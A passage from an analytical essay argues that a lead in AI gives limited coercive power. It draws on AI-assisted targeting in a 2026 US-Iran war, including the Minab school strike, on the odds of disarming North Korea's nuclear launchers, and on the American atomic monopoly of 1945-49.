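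But HSToday compares the first day to the opening hours of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which happened long before Maven existed. Both views could be partly right if AI mainly saved labour. Vision of Humanity reports that in exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that took about 2,000 people in 2003.

Choosing targets faster does not increase the number of aircraft and bombs available to hit them. The exercises set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, and at that rate a staff could approve 13,000 targets in 13 hours. The actual campaign took 38 days, an average of about 340 targets a day. It took longer partly because new targets kept appearing, but the supply of aircraft and weapons must also have limited the pace.

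#### The school in Minab

On the first day, an American Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Estimates of the dead range from at least 156 to nearly 200, most of them children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military compound, and the targeting data were about nine years out of date. Human Rights Activists News Agency, an American group cited by Vision of Humanity, counted more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war, about 15 per cent of them children.

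It is unclear whether AI contributed to the Minab strike. American officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely than a fault in new technology. RUSI's researchers agree that people failed to check the data, and think cuts to the offices that work to prevent civilian harm probably made this more likely. Burak Oktenli, a guest author for RUSI, blames the speed of the system in *The Hour That Worked*, saying it removed the time someone would have used to check.

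Oktenli contrasts this with the American raid on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when planners had confirmed every target in advance. He accepts that a few sites under observation for years were easier to check than thousands of new ones. That difference weakens the comparison, but it is also the problem with using AI to attack at scale. A program can add a building to a target list in seconds, but a person may need much longer to confirm what the building is now used for.

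The error also gave Iran material for propaganda. By 10 March, the studio Explosive Media had released an animated video about the school, according to Recorded Future.

### What the bombing left

The campaign destroyed much of Iran's navy and air defences, killed many of its leaders and hit about 1,450 industrial targets. Hegseth said in April that Iran's forces would be unable to fight effectively for years.

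Classified assessments from early May describe a much stronger Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times report, gives these findings:

- Iran kept about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and about 70 per cent of its missiles.
- It had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities.
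- It could again use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

Iran had roughly 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war, so 70 per cent would be about 1,750. The missing 30 per cent includes missiles that Iran fired, so the strikes destroyed less than 30 per cent. The White House rejected the assessments, and President Trump said Iran had only 18 or 19 per cent of its missiles left. The New York Times and The Washington Post relied on anonymous officials, but they separately reported similar figures. Iran's continued attacks on ships also make the president's figure hard to believe.

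Iran's missiles survived partly because the United States had too few bombs that could reach them. Commanders held back some bunker-busting bombs for possible wars with North Korea and China. They often sealed the entrances to underground sites instead of destroying what was inside, and Iran dug out many of the sites. American forces also fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks, about ten times as many as the Pentagon buys in a year, and more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors, about two years' production.

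A better model might have found more launchers, but it would not have made bombs penetrate deeper or factories deliver more bombs. AI also appears to have given Israel and the United States less of an advantage than their aircraft did. Iran could have downloaded a model that could summarise intelligence reports, but it had no satellites comparable to theirs to supply the information and no air force able to act on it.

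### Making a government comply

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between deterring a government from doing something and compelling it to do something. Compelling is usually harder, because the government must publicly give up something it already has and may fear that one concession will lead to another demand. A lead that deterred Iran from attacking might therefore still not make it surrender its uranium.

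Washington demanded that Iran give up enrichment, hand over its enriched uranium and reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Iran refused, and after a ceasefire on 7 April and failed talks in Pakistan, the United States blockaded Iran's ports. The CIA estimated in early May that Iran could withstand the blockade for at least 90 to 120 days before facing more severe hardship, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026). An American official told the newspaper that Iran's leaders had become more radical and more confident that they could outlast the United States.

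The two governments reached a memorandum of understanding in June, but it soon collapsed in a dispute over the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The blockade has hurt Iran's economy, which the International Monetary Fund forecasts will shrink by 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Al-Sharif's *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course*. Al-Sharif puts the war's cost to the United States at $48.3 billion so far, excluding repairs to its bases.

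On 4 December the head of Iran's national security council said its seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The US government says the shipping lanes are open and that it no longer needs a deal. The British navy's monitoring centre recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November, and oil cost over 30 per cent more than before the war. The American blockade had turned back 163 vessels, but Iran was still getting some oil past it.

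Iran's government has survived under Khamenei's son Mojtaba, with most of its missiles and without accepting the main American demands. Its nuclear position is less clear. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports no verified evidence that Iran has used the absence of inspectors to advance towards a weapon. The missing uranium could in theory supply up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran's parliament has debated leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

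The war gives little support to the reply Aschenbrenner could make, which is that the United States did not yet have superintelligence and a much larger lead would have produced a different result, though it might have. Israel knew where Iran's supreme leader would be on a particular morning, which is about as much as intelligence can offer, but killing him did not change what his government would accept. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that more militant subordinates often replaced the officials Israel killed.

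### Why a nuclear-armed state is different

The United States could attack Iran and survive its retaliation. Iranian strikes damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American bases, which was a serious military loss but one the country could bear. Attacking North Korea would be riskier, because a launcher that survived could carry a nuclear warhead, and greater Seoul has about 26 million people. Recent outside estimates put North Korea's arsenal at around 50 warheads.

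An attacker would therefore need to destroy every launcher that could fire one. Suppose North Korea has 20 launchers ready and an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 64 per cent that at least one survives.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | At least one of 20 survives | At least one of 50 survives |
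|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 64% | 92% |
| 99% | 18% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 5% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 20 launchers, the attacker would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of destroying each one. Missile defence would lower that requirement. If each surviving launcher fired one missile and interceptors stopped four out of five, a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would give the same result as the 99 per cent row. The risk of a nuclear explosion would still be 18 per cent, which few presidents would accept except in desperation.

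The calculation assumes that the attacker knows how many launchers exist. If intelligence has missed a tunnel with three of them, the attacker has almost no chance of destroying those three, however good its weapons are. The calculation could also understate the attacker's chances, because one successful intrusion into North Korea's command network might stop all 20 launchers at once. A plan that depends on such an intrusion could succeed or fail completely, and the attacker could not fully rehearse it.

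### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Advanced AI might let leading states find and disable hostile states' nuclear forces. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate missiles and better sensors were already making these forces easier to find and destroy. AI could speed this up by searching continuous satellite and drone images for mobile launchers, and it might find a way into the systems that pass on launch orders. Amodei's doubts about nuclear deterrence rest on possibilities like these. North Korea would be the easiest nuclear state to try this against, because it is small and has a limited arsenal and old air defences.

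The combat record is less encouraging for an attacker. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a survey commissioned by the US Air Force found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed one. By May 2026, Iran had lost about 30 per cent of its mobile launchers. AI may have contributed to this large improvement, but the figure is still far below 99.7 per cent. American and Israeli forces also had 38 days and control of the air, whereas an attack on nuclear launchers would have to succeed within minutes or hours.

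A state hiding its weapons can also improve its methods by building decoys, digging tunnels, moving launchers more often and using AI to plan all this. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help states deceive one another as well as find one another. A state that is behind in AI doesn't need the best model to confuse a sensor, and a false launcher costs much less than a real one. For the near future, the sceptics have the better argument. Their case would weaken if AI made sensors cheap enough to watch every road and tunnel entrance in a small country continuously.

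#### Why fear could come before capability

In a crisis, North Korea might fire first even if it only worried that AI had made its weapons useless. In the table, raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 80 to 99 per cent cuts the chance that at least one survives from 99 to 18 per cent. Kim Jong Un could wait out a crisis at 80 per cent, but at 99 per cent he would have a strong reason to fire first if he thought an attack was coming.

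North Korea wrote part of this reasoning into a law of September 2022, which provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces. The law also allows nuclear use if the government judges that an attack on its leadership is imminent. The killing of Khamenei gave Kim Jong Un a reason to keep both provisions. He could also authorize lower-ranking officers to launch, which would make it harder to disarm North Korea by killing him but increase the risk of a mistaken launch.

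Spying makes the danger harder to manage because a state that discovers a program inside its command network may be unable to tell whether it is meant only to copy messages or to block a launch order. The United States could promise not to interfere with North Korea's nuclear command, but it could hardly prove it was keeping the promise without revealing what access it had.

Fear could also keep North Korea from starting a crisis. Supporters of a lead can reasonably hope for this while relations are calm. The risk is greatest once fighting has begun, when Kim Jong Un may think he is about to lose his weapons whatever he does.

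### Four years of atomic monopoly

On paper, the United States once had a total lead in a decisive weapon. It tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and used two against Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. Anthropic, by comparison, hopes for an AI lead over China of one to two years.

American officials expected the monopoly to last longer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. In 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

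Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before the Americans had tested it, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took most of the four years between the first American and Soviet tests. Stealing an AI model's weights would save a thief much more of the work.

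The monopoly was also weaker in practice than it looked. The United States had only about 9 bombs in mid-1946 and 13 in mid-1947. By 1949 it had about 170, but by then the Soviet Union was about to test its own. American planners doubted that so few bombs could stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The United States was like a state that has the best AI model but has not yet built the forces to exploit it.

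During those years Stalin conceded little to the United States on the issues he cared about most. He rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until inspections were working. He tightened his control of Eastern Europe, and Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Soviet troops did leave northern Iran in 1946, but American diplomacy and an Iranian offer of oil rights may explain the withdrawal better than the bomb does.

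The American monopoly on the bomb may have prevented worse. Stalin did not invade Western Europe or shoot down the aircraft that supplied West Berlin. But his country was also exhausted by a war that had killed about 27 million of its people, so nobody can establish whether he would have behaved differently if the United States had had no bomb. The evidence fits the view that a lead can deter a major attack but does much less to change what a rival already controls.

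The Berlin blockade was the clearest test of whether the United States could use its monopoly on atomic weapons to coerce the Soviet Union. Stalin cut off land access to West Berlin in June 1948. In July, President Truman sent B-29s to Britain. Bombers of this type had attacked Hiroshima, but these aircraft were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Stalin did not lift the blockade until May 1949, ten months later, after American and British aircraft had shown that they could feed and heat the city through the winter.
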